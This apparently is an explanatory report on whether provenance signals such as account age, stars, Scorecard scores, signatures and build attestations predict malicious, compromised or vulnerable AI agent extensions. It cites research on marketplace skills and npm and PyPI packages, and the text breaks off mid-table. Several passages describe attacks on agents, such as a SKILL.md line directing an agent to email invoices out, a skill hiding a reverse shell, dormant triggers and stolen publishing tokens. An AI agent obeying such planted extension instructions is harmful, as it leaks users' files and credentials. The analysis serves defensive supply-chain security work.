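# Which Provenance Signals Predict Malicious or Compromised Agent Extensions

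## What agent extensions are and what it takes for a signal to predict harm

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks on a computer by reading files, running commands and calling online services. An agent extension is a third-party component that an agent loads to gain a new ability, much as a web browser loads add-ons. Extensions come as skills, plugins and MCP servers, and people mostly get them from public marketplaces. According to Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, most developers install without reading any of the source code.

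Instead of reading an extension, people judge it by where it came from: the age of the publisher's account, the number of stars, a badge, a signature. Each of these is a provenance signal, a checkable fact about an extension's origin and maintainers rather than its contents. Most of the evidence on whether such signals predict harm comes from package registries, public stores of reusable code such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python), which faced the same problem years before agents did. Interpreting that evidence requires defining "harm" carefully and accounting for how rare it is.

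### Skills, plugins and MCP servers

An agent skill is a folder. The common format, which coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all support, asks for a single file, SKILL.md; Agent Skills' *Specification* makes scripts, reference documents and templates optional. A small invented skill for reading bills might look like this:

```
invoice-reader/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── extract.py
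└── references/
    └── formats.md

SKILL.md:
---
name: invoice-reader
description: Finds totals and due dates in PDF invoices.
  Use when the user asks about bills.
---
1. Run scripts/extract.py on each PDF in the folder.
2. List the totals, earliest due date first.
```

When the agent starts, it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, roughly 100 tokens (word fragments) apiece. When a user asks which bills are due, the agent matches the request to the description, loads the rest of SKILL.md and follows its instructions, in this case by running extract.py. Both the script and the text of SKILL.md can therefore cause harm. The script can do anything an ordinary program can. The text instructs the agent, so an added line telling it to email each invoice to an outside address would do damage without any code.

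Anthropic describes a plugin for its coding agent, Claude Code, as a directory of skills, MCP servers, hooks and other parts that installs as one unit. A hook is a command that the agent runs automatically at a set moment, such as after every file edit. An enabled plugin is part of every session, even if the user never calls on it.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, for example to search a mailbox or query a database. The Model Context Protocol documentation distinguishes local servers, which typically serve one client, from remote servers, which serve many. A remote server never touches the user's disk directly, but it receives whatever the agent sends, and its operator can change the code at any time without releasing a version for others to inspect.

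Anyone with a GitHub account can publish a skill. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 42,447 skill listings in December 2025 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, which mainly index skills in public GitHub repositories. It traced the listings to 5,326 authors, 83% of them individuals and the rest organisations. The median author had three skills, eight followers and an account 8.5 years old. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, counted 98,380 skills on the same two sites in January 2026, and a later refresh found 12.6 times as many.

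OpenClaw, another agent, has its own marketplace, ClawHub, where most of its users find their skills, according to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal (2026). For Claude Code, a marketplace is a file that lists plugins and where to fetch each one. Anthropic runs official and community marketplaces, and anybody else can set one up. The official MCP registry also points to software hosted elsewhere. In the Model Context Protocol guide's example, the entry for an email server names an npm package. Many MCP servers are ordinary packages from registries such as npm, so what researchers have learned about bad packages applies to them directly.

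### Why an extension can do what its user can

The agent runs with the permissions of the user who started it, and so does any script or local server that the agent starts. Anthropic warns that when a plugin runs something, "it runs as you", even if the plugin comes from Anthropic's official marketplace. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends that applications warn users about this and run local servers in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach.

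Kapner finds that Claude Code plugins have no central vetting, code signing or sandbox. They can access the terminal, local files and environment variables, where programs commonly keep passwords and the keys to online services. Liu, Chen and colleagues found a skill named math-calculator that did arithmetic but also opened a reverse shell, which gives an outsider a command line on the user's machine. Browser add-ons run in a sandbox, but Liu, Wang and colleagues group skills and MCP servers with npm packages, which get full code execution after minimal vetting.

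### The signals people use

| Signal | What a person can check | Why people lean on it |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer count | How many accounts can publish a new version | A second person may notice a bad change |
| Account age | When the publisher opened the account | Throwaway accounts are young |
| Repository age | When the project began | A hasty fake has no history |
| Disclosure policy | Whether a file tells outsiders how to report a flaw | Somebody probably handles the reports |
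| Recent activity | Date of the last change or release | Somebody is around to fix things |
| Stars and installs | How many people bookmarked or installed it | Many users would have noticed trouble |
| Verified name | Whether the publisher controls a given domain or account | Makes it harder to pose as a known company |
| Signature | Whether the holder of a certain key signed this exact file | Exposes tampering after signing |
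| Build attestation | A signed statement of which source code and build system produced the file | Exposes a file made from other code |

### Malicious, compromised, vulnerable

The reasons in the last column concern different kinds of trouble. An extension is malicious if its author built it to do harm, compromised if somebody took over a legitimate project and made it harmful, and vulnerable if an honest mistake leaves it open to attack. A signal can be informative about one of these and useless for the others.

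Suppose someone opens an account on Monday and uploads an extension called invoice-reader on Tuesday. Its script, extract.py, reads invoices but also sends the user's login keys to a server abroad. The account's age would flag this extension. The lack of a disclosure policy would add little, since many harmless hobby projects lack one too.

Suppose an honest developer has a nine-year-old account and a calendar plugin with 4,000 stars. A thief steals her publishing token and releases version 2.3, which copies out users' files. Her account age, stars and verified name stay the same because they describe her, not the release. The release itself may differ. If the thief built it on a laptop, it lacks the build attestation that version 2.2 had. Maintainer count is hard to interpret here because a sole maintainer has no colleague to notice the odd release, but every extra maintainer is one more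 account to steal.

A database company might publish an MCP server under its own verified domain, signed and attested, with six maintainers. If the server pastes text from documents straight into a shell command, a document containing the right string can run commands on the user's machine. The origin signals are all accurate, because the file does come from the company's source code, but that code contains the flaw. The user's safety depends on whether somebody reports the flaw and the company repairs it, and a disclosure policy or recent activity might have some bearing on that.

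Studies often count malicious authors, takeovers and negligent developers together. Liu, Wang and colleagues separate them when describing the threat, but concede that their detector cannot tell intent from carelessness. They report that 26.1% of 31,132 skills contain at least one "vulnerability". About half of those (12.8% of all skills) show only poor habits, such as not pinning the version of a package they depend on. Another 5.2% of all skills show patterns that the team reads as strongly suggesting malice. When the team examined the 87 riskiest skills by hand, it found clear signs of intent in 23. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues, who required both harmful behaviour and evidence of intent, counted 0.16% of skills on the same two marketplaces. The highest figure is more than 160 times the lowest, and a signal that predicts one may not predict the other.

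### From a signal to a prediction

The base rate is the share of all items that are bad. Recall is the share of bad items that the signal flags, and precision is the share of flagged items that are bad. The likelihood ratio is recall divided by the share of good items that the signal flags. The odds ratio, which papers report most often, is the odds that a flagged item is bad divided by the odds that an unflagged item is bad.

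Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380 by running suspicious candidates in a sandbox and reviewing the results by hand. A hypothetical signal might flag 60% of the malicious skills and 11% of the rest. The 60% is not based on any measurement. The 11% comes from the share of skill authors in the Liu and Wang sample whose accounts were less than a year old, so the signal could stand for "new account".

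| | Signal fires | Signal silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 94 | 63 | 157 |
| Everything else | 10,805 | 87,418 | 98,223 |
| Total | 10,899 | 87,481 | 98,380 |

The signal flags about 10,900 skills, of which about 94 are malicious, a precision of 0.86%. Its likelihood ratio is 60/11, or about 5.5, and its odds ratio is (94 × 87,418) / (63 × 10,805), or about 12. Despite these ratios, more than 99 of every 100 flagged skills are not malicious.

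This is because, for any signal, the odds that a skill is bad after the signal fires equal the odds before it fires times the likelihood ratio. The starting odds are 157 to 98,223, or 1 to 626, and a likelihood ratio of 5.5 raises them to about 1 to 115. To reach 50% precision, the signal would have to fire at about 626 times the rate on bad skills as on good ones. If it still caught 60% of bad skills, it would have to fire on fewer than one in a thousand good ones.

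In principle, several weak signals together can show that a skill is more likely than not malicious. Four signals of this strength would be enough if they were independent of one another, with a combined likelihood ratio near 885. But only about 20 of the 157 malicious skills would set off all four. The signals are also not independent, because a week-old account tends to have no followers, stars or history.

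Whether a precision of 0.86% is useful depends on how the signal is used. A marketplace that banned every flagged skill would remove about 10,800 harmless ones. Someone choosing among twenty similar skills loses little by skipping the flagged ones, and 0.07% of unflagged skills are malicious, compared with 0.16% of all skills.

The base rate is uncertain, and precision depends on it. Liu, Chen and colleagues call the 157 a lower bound. They reviewed a tenth of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed and judged that 93% of that sample held dormant triggers that a 60-second run had not set off. Counting every such skill as malicious, which is probably too harsh, puts the base rate near 4% and the precision of the invented signal near 19%. If the signal had the same true and false positive rates for detecting the 26.1% of skills with any "vulnerability", its precision would be 66%.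 So a study that groups careless skills with malicious ones can make a signal look like a good detector of malice when it mostly finds carelessness.

Test sets can also hide the problem when they contain a high share of malicious skills. Liu, Chen and colleagues measured 99.6% precision for their detection pipeline on 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills, a base rate of 50%. A detector that catches every bad skill and wrongly flags 1% of good ones would have 99% precision on that set but 14% across the 98,380. Scanners that look at content have the same problem. Liu, Chen and colleagues put the precision of Cisco's Skill Scanner on real marketplace data at 1.1% at most.

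Odds ratios are also easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues found flaws in 40.6% of skills that bundle scripts and 24.2% of skills that do not, an odds ratio of 2.12. They write that skills with scripts are 2.12 times more likely to be vulnerable, but the ratio of the two percentages is 1.68. The two measures are nearly equal for rare outcomes, but for common ones the odds ratio makes the difference look larger.

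Recall can also be misleading when many malicious items come from one publisher. A single publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills, so a signal that happened to match only that publisher's skills would have a recall of 54%.

### Popularity bias and removal bias

Popular projects have more flaws on record because more people look for them. Two MCP servers might have ten flaws each, but one has 50,000 users and the other has twelve. If security researchers report eight flaws in the first and nobody examines the second, a study that counts reported flaws would conclude that stars and installs predict vulnerability, when they actually predict how closely people examine a project. The same bias affects disclosure policies, since projects that invite reports tend to receive more of them.

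Removal bias arises because marketplaces delete malicious items once somebody finds them, so later crawls miss them. Liu, Wang and colleagues could not analyse 7,353 skills, 17.3% of their initial crawl, because the repositories had gone, and they suspect that a disproportionate share of these were malicious. If even 1% were, that would be about 74 skills, about three times the 23 in which they found clear signs of intent. All 157 skills in the Liu and Chen collection have since disappeared from the marketplaces too. Removal can also affect the signals. When Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat-research team, reported five malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw banned the accounts behind them. If marketplaces catch new accounts sooner than old ones, the malicious skills left in a dataset will come disproportionately from old accounts, and account age will look like a weaker signal than it was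 at upload.

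## The view that well-kept projects are safer

People who recommend checking how a project is run are usually worried about careless mistakes. They reason that if a second person reads every change, somebody still fixes bugs, and outsiders know where to report a flaw, the developers are probably careful and should leave fewer holes for attackers. Sonatype's *Open Source Security Practices*, a chapter in its annual supply-chain report for 2023, advises businesses to choose well-maintained projects that review their code, and to keep watching them in case the maintenance stops.

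The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body under the Linux Foundation, is more guarded. It offers a badge to projects that certify their own good practices, partly because review by several people can find vulnerabilities that are otherwise hard to spot. But it warns that no set of practices can guarantee defect-free software.

If this view is right, projects with better habits should have fewer vulnerabilities. Most tests of this prediction come from Nusrat Zahan and Laurie Williams at North Carolina State University, and they use OpenSSF's Scorecard tool to measure habits.

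### How Scorecard computes its total

Scorecard is a program that inspects a GitHub repository and scores it on 18 checks. Each check gives a number from 0 to 10, or −1 if the program finds too little evidence or hits an error. Each also has a weight for the risk it addresses: 10 for critical, 7.5 for high, 5 for medium and 2.5 for low. Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues (2022), in *OpenSSF Scorecard*, describe the checks, of which these matter most here:

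| Check | What earns a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Code-Review | Somebody other than the author approved recent changes | 7.5 |
| Maintained | Roughly weekly activity over the past 90 days | 7.5 |
| Branch-Protection | Rules against pushing changes straight into the main code | 7.5 |
| Vulnerabilities | No known flaws left unfixed | 7.5 |
| Security-Policy | A file on how to report flaws | 5 |
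| Contributors | Recent contributors from at least three organisations | 2.5 |

The total is a weighted average:

total = sum of (weight × score) ÷ sum of weights

Checks that return −1 are left out of both the sum of weighted scores and the sum of weights. Suppose a calendar plugin scores 10 on Maintained, 0 on Code-Review, 0 on Security-Policy and 10 on a low-weight check for a licence, and every other check returns −1. Its total is (75 + 0 + 0 + 25) ÷ 22.5, or 4.4. If the author adds a policy file that earns full marks, the total rises to 6.7. When all 18 checks return a score, the weights add up to 105, and the same file adds about half a point.

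Scorecard's Security-Policy check is a weak test of how a project handles security reports. In 2022 it only looked for a file named SECURITY.md. By 2025 the score also depended on whether the file gave contact details, guidance and disclosure instructions (Zahan, 2025, *Evaluation of Security Practices Towards the Enhancement of Software Supply Chain Security*). A project can get full marks without answering any reports. Some projects take reports by email or through their public list of issues, so they can get 0 even if they answer every one. Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues checked 50 repositories by hand and found 11 with an arrangement like this.

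None of the 18 checks counts maintainers, meaning accounts that can publish a release. The Contributors check instead reads the employer field on people's GitHub profiles.

In 2022 an empty repository scored 10 out of 10 on four other Scorecard checks, because they search for risky patterns and found none. Scorecard's developers have since changed three of the four to return −1 when there is nothing to inspect. OpenSSF describes the checks as heuristics that produce false positives and false negatives. Since version 5, users can also look up single facts, such as whether a repository is archived, instead of relying on a score.

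### 2022: higher scores, more reported vulnerabilities

In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?*, Zahan, Shohan and colleagues (2022) expected packages with higher total security scores to have fewer reported vulnerabilities, but found that they had more.

The team looked up 767,389 npm and 191,158 PyPI packages with Scorecard results in two public vulnerability databases, OSV and Snyk, and found 5,916 vulnerabilities across 2,422 packages. The team then trained four regression models on 70% of the packages to predict a package's vulnerability count from its scores on individual checks, and tested them on the other 30%.

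R-squared is the share of the variation in the counts that a model accounts for. It is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for a model that always guesses the average, and negative for a model that does worse than that.

| Model | R-squared |
|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares (a straight-line fit) | 0.09 |
| Decision tree | 0.11 |
| Gradient boosting (many trees, each correcting the last) | 0.12 |
| Random forest (the average of many trees) | −0.008 |

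Even the best model left 88% of the variation in vulnerability counts unexplained. Apart from a check on pinned dependencies, which the team set aside as unreliable, the most useful inputs were Security-Policy, Maintained, Code-Review and Branch-Protection. The team recommended these four practices to minimise vulnerabilities, but that doesn't follow from the ranking, because a check can improve the model's predictions even if it is associated with more vulnerabilities.

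A fifth model used only the total score. Each extra point was associated with about 0.5 more reported vulnerabilities (p < 0.001). The average package had about two, excluding four extreme cases, so a score five points higher would be associated with about 2.5 more, which exceeds that average. But the R-squared was 0.04, so the total score is a poor predictor of either more or fewer reported vulnerabilities.

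The bigger problem is that the study included only packages with at least one reported vulnerability, 2,422 in all. This can reverse the apparent relationship between upkeep and flaws. For example, if 10 of 100 well-kept packages have three reported flaws each, 40 of 100 neglected ones have two each, and the rest have none, the well-kept packages average 0.3 flaws and the neglected ones 0.8. Among only the packages with flaws, the averages are 3 and 2, so good upkeep appears to go with more flaws. Nobody knows whether the real figures look like this, but the study's design can't rule it out.

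Popularity bias is another possible reason. On average, a package in the sample had 72 million downloads over a year and 427 other packages that depended directly on it. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues suggested this explanation, but they did not control for popularity and called for more research. *DCI* (2026), which proposes an index of how far to trust a dependency, already presents popularity as the explanation.

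### 2025: higher scores, fewer open vulnerabilities

Zahan and Williams (2025), in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption*, revisited the question with a sample about sixty times as large. They started from 2.1 million npm packages and kept those that had a GitHub repository not shared with other packages, depended on at least one other package, and had at least one package depending on them. Scorecard could score about 146,000 of the 172,999 that remained.

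They also changed the main outcome to the number of vulnerabilities still open in a package and in everything it depends on. The mean was 16.4 and the median was 1, because a minority of repositories had dozens or hundreds. They also measured how long a package took to replace a vulnerable dependency once a fix was out, and to adopt any new version of a dependency.

High-scoring repositories may differ from the rest in size, age or popularity, and those differences could produce the result. Zahan and Williams addressed this with propensity score matching, which Zahan's dissertation explains for a sample of 145,817 repositories. A repository counts as high-scoring if its total score is in the top quarter. A statistical model estimates each repository's chance of being high-scoring from six characteristics: number of contributors, time since the last commit, downloads, direct dependencies,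 age and size. The procedure pairs each high-scoring repository with a low-scoring one that has nearly the same estimated chance. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is the estimated effect of a high score.

*Assumptions to Evidence*, the retitled August 2025 revision of the study, reports that high-scoring repositories had 5.2 fewer open vulnerabilities, replaced vulnerable dependencies 216.8 days sooner and adopted new versions 52.3 days sooner. These differences are roughly a third, a fifth and a twelfth of the overall averages in the first version (16.4 vulnerabilities, 1,085 days and 634 days).

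These numbers support the view better than anything from 2022, but they have limits. The top quarter begins at a total of only 3 out of 10, so the comparison is mostly between neglected repositories and slightly less neglected ones. It doesn't show whether a project with a total of 9 is safer than one with 7. The median repository also had just one open vulnerability, so the average reduction of 5.2 must come mainly from repositories with many.

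The result for repair times is fragile. The first version of the study split the sample at the median and used five control variables instead of six. In that version, matching gave the opposite result, with high-scoring repositories taking 74.7 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies. Only 15% of the repositories had data on this measure, because the others had no vulnerable dependency with a fix to adopt.

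The effect also varies with the kind of project. Zahan divided the repositories into thirds on each characteristic and reported the third with the strongest effect. High scorers had 11.0 fewer open vulnerabilities among the oldest repositories and 9.4 fewer among the most recently active. But in some of the thirds reported for the speed of adopting new versions, high scorers were slower, by 146 days among the smallest repositories, 146 days among the least downloaded and 212 days among the least active. Most agent skills come from individuals with few followers, so these figures may be more relevant to them.

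Matching can only balance factors the researchers measured. Zahan and Williams acknowledge that money, expertise or a security-minded culture might produce both high scores and fewer vulnerabilities. They observed each repository at one moment, so they can't show that the good habits came first.

### Why the sign changed

Zahan and Williams attribute the 2022 result to a small sample, missing controls and the comparison of recent practices with every vulnerability ever reported. The sample size is the weakest of these explanations, because an association with a p-value below 0.001 is unlikely to be due to chance, even in a small sample. However, the way the earlier study selected packages could well have produced the association.

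The time mismatch probably matters a great deal. If outsiders have reported ten flaws in a busy project and its maintainers have fixed them all, the project counts as 10 in the 2022 study and 0 in the 2025 study. An abandoned project with one unfixed flaw counts as 1 in both. The 2022 study's lifetime count of reports partly reflects how many people looked for flaws, while the 2025 study's count of open flaws partly reflects whether anyone fixed them.

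The 2025 count also includes vulnerabilities in dependencies, which seem to make up most of it. In May 2022, when Scorecard's Vulnerabilities check covered only the package itself, it found unfixed flaws in 12 packages across npm and PyPI. In Zahan's later data, with dependencies included, 32% of repositories scored 0 on the check, meaning they had ten or more open vulnerabilities. A project untouched for five years will still list five-year-old versions of its dependencies, so upkeep is bound to predict a count that includes them.

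Dependencies can also push the association the other way. *AgOSS* (2026) compared 55 repositories of agricultural software with 11 others. The 11 had better Scorecard totals (median 5.2 against 3.3) but also more vulnerabilities, consistent with their having more dependencies. Vulnerabilities per dependency did not differ between the groups. With only 66 repositories this is weak evidence, but it shows why the 2025 study needed to control for dependencies.

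A vulnerable dependency doesn't always make a package vulnerable. *A Survey on Common Threats in npm and PyPi Registries* (Kaplan and Qian, 2021) cites a finding that 73.3% of packages with outdated dependencies were safe because they never used the vulnerable code. Some of the 5.2 vulnerabilities that separate high scorers from low scorers were therefore probably harmless.

The association between Scorecard's total score and vulnerability counts may also be partly circular. Zahan and Williams took many of their vulnerability counts from Scorecard's own Vulnerabilities check, which starts at 10 and loses a point for each open flaw until it reaches 0. They dropped this check when they tested practices one by one. But Scorecard's total normally includes it, and they describe the total as a weighted average of all 18 checks. If the check stayed in, having fewer vulnerabilities automatically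 raised a repository's score, which would account for part of the association.

Twelve checks returned a score for nearly every repository in Zahan's data, and their weights add up to 67.5. If only those twelve count, going from 10 to 0 on Vulnerabilities lowers the total by 7.5 × 10 ÷ 67.5, or 1.1 points. The median total was 2.0 and the high-scoring group began at 3, so this one check could decide which group a repository belonged to.

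The published averages suggest, however, that the total left out the Vulnerabilities check. Weighting Zahan's average scores on the twelve checks gives a mean total of 2.8 with Vulnerabilities and 2.3 without it, and Zahan reports a mean of 2.4. This evidence is indirect, and rerunning the analysis with the check explicitly removed would settle the matter. The 2022 study doesn't have this problem, because no package in it had an open vulnerability by Scorecard's count at the time.

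### More maintainers: more reviewers, more accounts

The case for several maintainers rests on Linus's law, named after the creator of Linux, the idea that with enough people looking, every bug is easy for somebody to find. Zahan, Shohan and colleagues report that Meneely and Williams tested it in 2009 and found that projects with more developers had more vulnerabilities. That result has the same weakness as the 2022 study, since projects with many developers tend to be large and popular.

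The 2025 work controlled for the number of contributors, so it doesn't directly show whether projects with several contributors do better than those with one. Among the third of repositories with the most contributors, those with high Scorecard totals had 8.2 (29%) fewer open vulnerabilities than those with low totals.

Having more contributors doesn't guarantee code review either. Contributors and Code-Review scores have a correlation of 0.61 in the first version of the 2025 study. But of the 50 repositories that Zahan, Kanakiya and colleagues read for this check, nine had more than one contributor and no review.

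In the first version of the 2025 study, Code-Review was the only one of the five individual practices the researchers matched on that was associated with more open vulnerabilities. Zahan and Williams think this is because review helps to uncover flaws. That is plausible for a project's own code, but less so for flaws in its dependencies, which seem to dominate the study's count, because other people find and report those.

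More accounts also mean a higher risk of takeover. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 1% chance per year of taking over any given account. A package with one maintainer then has a 1% chance of a takeover each year, and a package with six has about a 5.9% chance, assuming the accounts are equally well protected. More maintainers reduce this risk only if a second person has to approve each release.

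The count on an extension's page also leaves out most of the accounts that the extension depends on. Kaplan and Qian, citing earlier npm research, report that a developer who uses one library implicitly trusts about 80 other packages, and so the accounts behind them. Some popular maintainers contribute to hundreds of packages, and some packages reach more than 100,000 others through dependency chains. An MCP server with one careful maintainer can therefore depend on dozens of other people's accounts.

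Vulnerability research mostly counts the people who contributed code, but takeover risk depends on how many people can publish, and the two numbers can differ widely.

### Disclosure policy, age and upkeep

No study seems to have tested whether a disclosure policy by itself predicts safer software. *On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (2025) is the closest in subject, but it covers how projects receive vulnerability reports, not whether those projects are safer.

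The limited evidence on security policies comes from the two Scorecard studies, which disagree. In the 2022 study, Security-Policy was the top-ranked input in two of the four models. In the first version of the 2025 study, it was not among the five most important practices for open vulnerabilities or repair time, and it ranked fifth for the speed of adopting new versions. Projects that invite vulnerability reports tend to receive more of them, so the high rank in 2022 is weak evidence that a security policy indicates a safer project.

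Policies are also rare. In 2022, 3.2% of npm packages and 2.6% of PyPI packages had one, according to Scorecard, as did 6.8% of repositories in Zahan's later npm sample. The lack of a policy is therefore weak evidence of any rare kind of harm. If 93.2% of ordinary projects have no policy and every bad project lacks one too, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.932, or about 1.07, so lacking a policy would raise the odds that a project is bad by at most about 7%. Having a policy could be more informative, but requiring one would mean rejecting more than nine projects in ten.

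The evidence that repository age predicts security is also weak. Kaplan and Qian could not establish any relationship between the two. They cite research that found most vulnerabilities in packages older than 28 months, with the more severe ones also tending to be in older packages, but people have had longer to find and report vulnerabilities in those packages. The 2025 study doesn't clarify the role of age much. In its first version, high scores were associated with faster repairs in newer repositories and slower repairs in older ones, whereas in Zahan's dissertation high scores helped most in the oldest third.

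Upkeep has the strongest evidence of the three. In the first version of the 2025 study, Maintained was the most important practice for both speed measures and the second most important for open vulnerabilities. In the matching analysis, it was associated with fewer open vulnerabilities and faster adoption of new versions, but slower repair of vulnerable dependencies.

Sonatype's figures support its advice only weakly. Of the 1,176,407 projects in its 2023 data, about 10% scored above 0 on Maintained, and these had only "slightly lower rates of vulnerability" than the rest. Java projects scored 3.1 times as high as JavaScript projects on Maintained and 1.7 times as high on Code-Review, yet 15% of Java projects and 16% of JavaScript projects had unpatched vulnerabilities. The two groups differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves little, but the gap would probably be wider if upkeep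 and review had large effects.

Upkeep also changes over time. Sonatype found that 18.6% of the projects that counted as maintained in 2022 no longer did a year later. Neglect is also too common to be a strong warning sign. In Zahan's sample, 86.7% of repositories scored 0 on Maintained, so the likelihood ratio of a 0 score for a rare harm is at most about 1.15. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) cites an analysis of software containers in which 69% of dependencies scored 0. Many of these are presumably small, finished packages that need no weekly changes.

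### Why these samples contain little malice

Both of Zahan's studies measure honest mistakes and how quickly people fix them. The sampling methods would have removed most malicious packages. In 2022 the team discarded any entry that had neither a standard vulnerability number nor a link to a patch, and registries generally delete malware instead of patching it. The 2025 sample included only packages that at least one other package depended on, which would rarely be true of a week-old fake. About 27,000 of the 172,999 repositories that passed the filters produced no score. Zahan checked 100 of those by hand and found that the main reason was that the repositories had become private or disappeared from GitHub. Removal bias may therefore affect this sample too.

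The reasoning behind the view also has little to do with malice, because it assumes that authors want their code to be safe and differ in how hard they try. An author who means to steal login keys may be just as diligent as an honest one about licences, weekly commits and a policy file. None of these studies compared Scorecard totals with whether a package was built to do harm.

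## The view that a verified origin is what counts

Supporters of signing point out that a project's upkeep, age and stars don't show whether the file an agent downloads is the one the project's developers made. A cryptographic signature ties a particular file to a known signer and source, and makes later tampering detectable.

GitHub, which owns npm, made this case when it added signed build records to the registry. Its *Introducing npm package provenance* (2023) says that users can read a package's contents before installing it but can't tell from them where the package came from. GitHub wanted a verifiable link from each package to its exact source code. The records follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for describing how software was built.

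PyPI (2024) gave similar reasons and added that a public log of signatures helps protect users even if someone breaks into PyPI. Sigstore, the public signing service that both registries use, emphasises the convenience of having no keys to look after. OpenSSF lists the spread of SLSA, Sigstore and trusted publishing among its achievements of 2025. Trusted publishing means releasing from a registered build system instead of with a stored password or token. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, sums up its appeal as "Can't steal what you don't have" and lists six registries that support it, including npm and PyPI.

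### From private keys to short-lived certificates

Traditional signing starts with a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes. The developer signs the digest with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. The developer has to keep the private key secret for years, publish the public key where users can find it, and renew it before it expires.

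Some registries, including npm, sign packages themselves. This is easier for developers but gives users less assurance. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu et al., 2024) explains that a registry's signature can't expose changes made while the registry was handling the package.

Newer systems replace the developer's key with the identity of a build system. Suppose a developer keeps the code of a calendar MCP server on GitHub and publishes it on npm:

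1. She tells npm once which GitHub repository, and which workflow in it, may publish the package. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs on its own machines, in this case to build and upload a release.
2. When she makes a release, GitHub runs the workflow and gives it an identity token, a signed message that names the repository, the workflow and the branch or tag of the code.
3. npm compares the token with her registration and lets the workflow upload the package. She needs no stored publishing token, so a thief has none to steal.
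4. The workflow creates a temporary pair of keys and asks Sigstore for a certificate. Sigstore checks the workflow's identity, issues a short-lived certificate that binds the key to that identity, and enters it in a public log that nobody can quietly edit.
5. The workflow writes a build attestation, which pairs the digest of the finished file with the repository, the workflow and the commit (a saved state of the code). It signs the attestation with the temporary key and discards the key.
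6. npm stores the attestation with the package and displays it on the package's page.

The first three steps make up trusted publishing. PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025) describes a similar procedure in which the build system gets a short-lived upload token for each build. The remaining steps produce what npm calls provenance. GitHub's *npm provenance public beta* (2023) outlines the exchange with Sigstore.

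PyPI's default attestation is a narrower claim. According to PyPI's *Security model and considerations*, it means only that an authorised publisher, such as a particular build system working from a particular repository, published the project. PyPI's *Attestation internals* explains that the signer's identity has to match the project's trusted publisher. PyPI rejects any attestation it can't verify.

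### How a client checks an attestation

A client program computes the digest of the downloaded file and compares it with the digest in the attestation. It verifies the signature with the key in the certificate and confirms that Sigstore issued and logged the certificate. Finally, it compares the repository in the certificate with the one the user expects.

ONNX, an open-source project for exchanging AI models, gives its users a one-line command that does all this. They enter the file's name and the address of the project's repository. If a user copies that address from the page of a fake package, the check will pass, because the fake does come from the attacker's repository.

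The standard npm client doesn't block packages that lack an attestation. Ledger's *Package attestation*, a guide for developers, explains that npm users have to run a separate command after installation to check attestations. The guide says that pnpm, another program for installing npm packages, can refuse a release before installation if earlier releases had stronger evidence of origin. Users have to switch this check on. Santos-Grueiro's *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had done so.

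It is also hard to tell whether two releases have the same signer, because the certificate names the branch or tag as well as the repository and workflow. Many projects use a new tag for every release. Santos-Grueiro looked at 165 packages across several registries with at least two releases signed through Sigstore. A rule that required the whole identity in the certificate to stay the same raised an alert for 125 of them (75.8%). Ignoring the branch or tag cut this to 23 (13.9%).

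### What a valid signature proves

If every check passes, the user knows which workflow in which repository signed the file, which commit the signer recorded, and that nobody has changed the file since. None of this shows that the signer is honest or that the source code is safe. npm's documentation warns that provenance "does not guarantee the package has no malicious code".

If the developer of the invented invoice-reader, which steals login keys, published it on npm from a public GitHub repository, it would get a valid attestation. According to GitHub's *npm provenance general availability* (2023), provenance is available only for public packages built from public repositories, so the code that sends out the keys would be public, but somebody would still have to read it. When a user opens the provenance details, npm checks that the repository and commit still exist and shows an error if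 they don't.

On PyPI, attestations mainly expose changes made to a file after the build, for example on a third-party mirror, and let users notice when a project's trusted publisher changes. They also helped responders audit the 2024 compromise of Ultralytics, a popular Python package, according to Martin-Jones in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. But an attacker who controls the publishing workflow can produce a valid attestation for a malicious release.

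The recorded commit can also be misleading, because some workflows change the version number, save the change as a new commit and then publish. The attestation names the commit that started the workflow, which may not be the one the published file was built from. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, found this while testing whether an outsider could rebuild published packages from their source.

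Rebuilding is a stricter test than checking an attestation because it doesn't rely on the build system's record of what it did. Solarin and colleagues wrote a program that finds a package's source code, builds it again and compares the result with the published file. A rebuild passed if the two files or their contents were identical, or if they differed only in a fixed list of parts that don't run, such as documentation and package metadata. They ran the program on 34,005 packages from npm, PyPI, RubyGems (for Ruby) and crates.io (for Rust).

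Many honest packages failed the rebuild test. Among packages without attestations whose rebuild finished, 52.9% passed on npm, 64.6% on PyPI, 79.4% on RubyGems and 87.4% on crates.io. The team then studied 134 attested packages that it couldn't reproduce byte for byte. All fourteen causes it listed are ordinary side effects of building software, and the most common was a different version of a build tool or dependency. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence of tampering.

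### How many packages carry a signature

Schorlemmer and colleagues measured signing from 2015 to 2023 in four registries: PyPI, Maven Central (for Java), Docker Hub (for software containers) and Hugging Face (for AI models). They checked packages with at least five versions. The figures for 2023 were:

| Registry | Items signed | Signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% | 72.9% |
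| Docker Hub | 1.0% | 100% |
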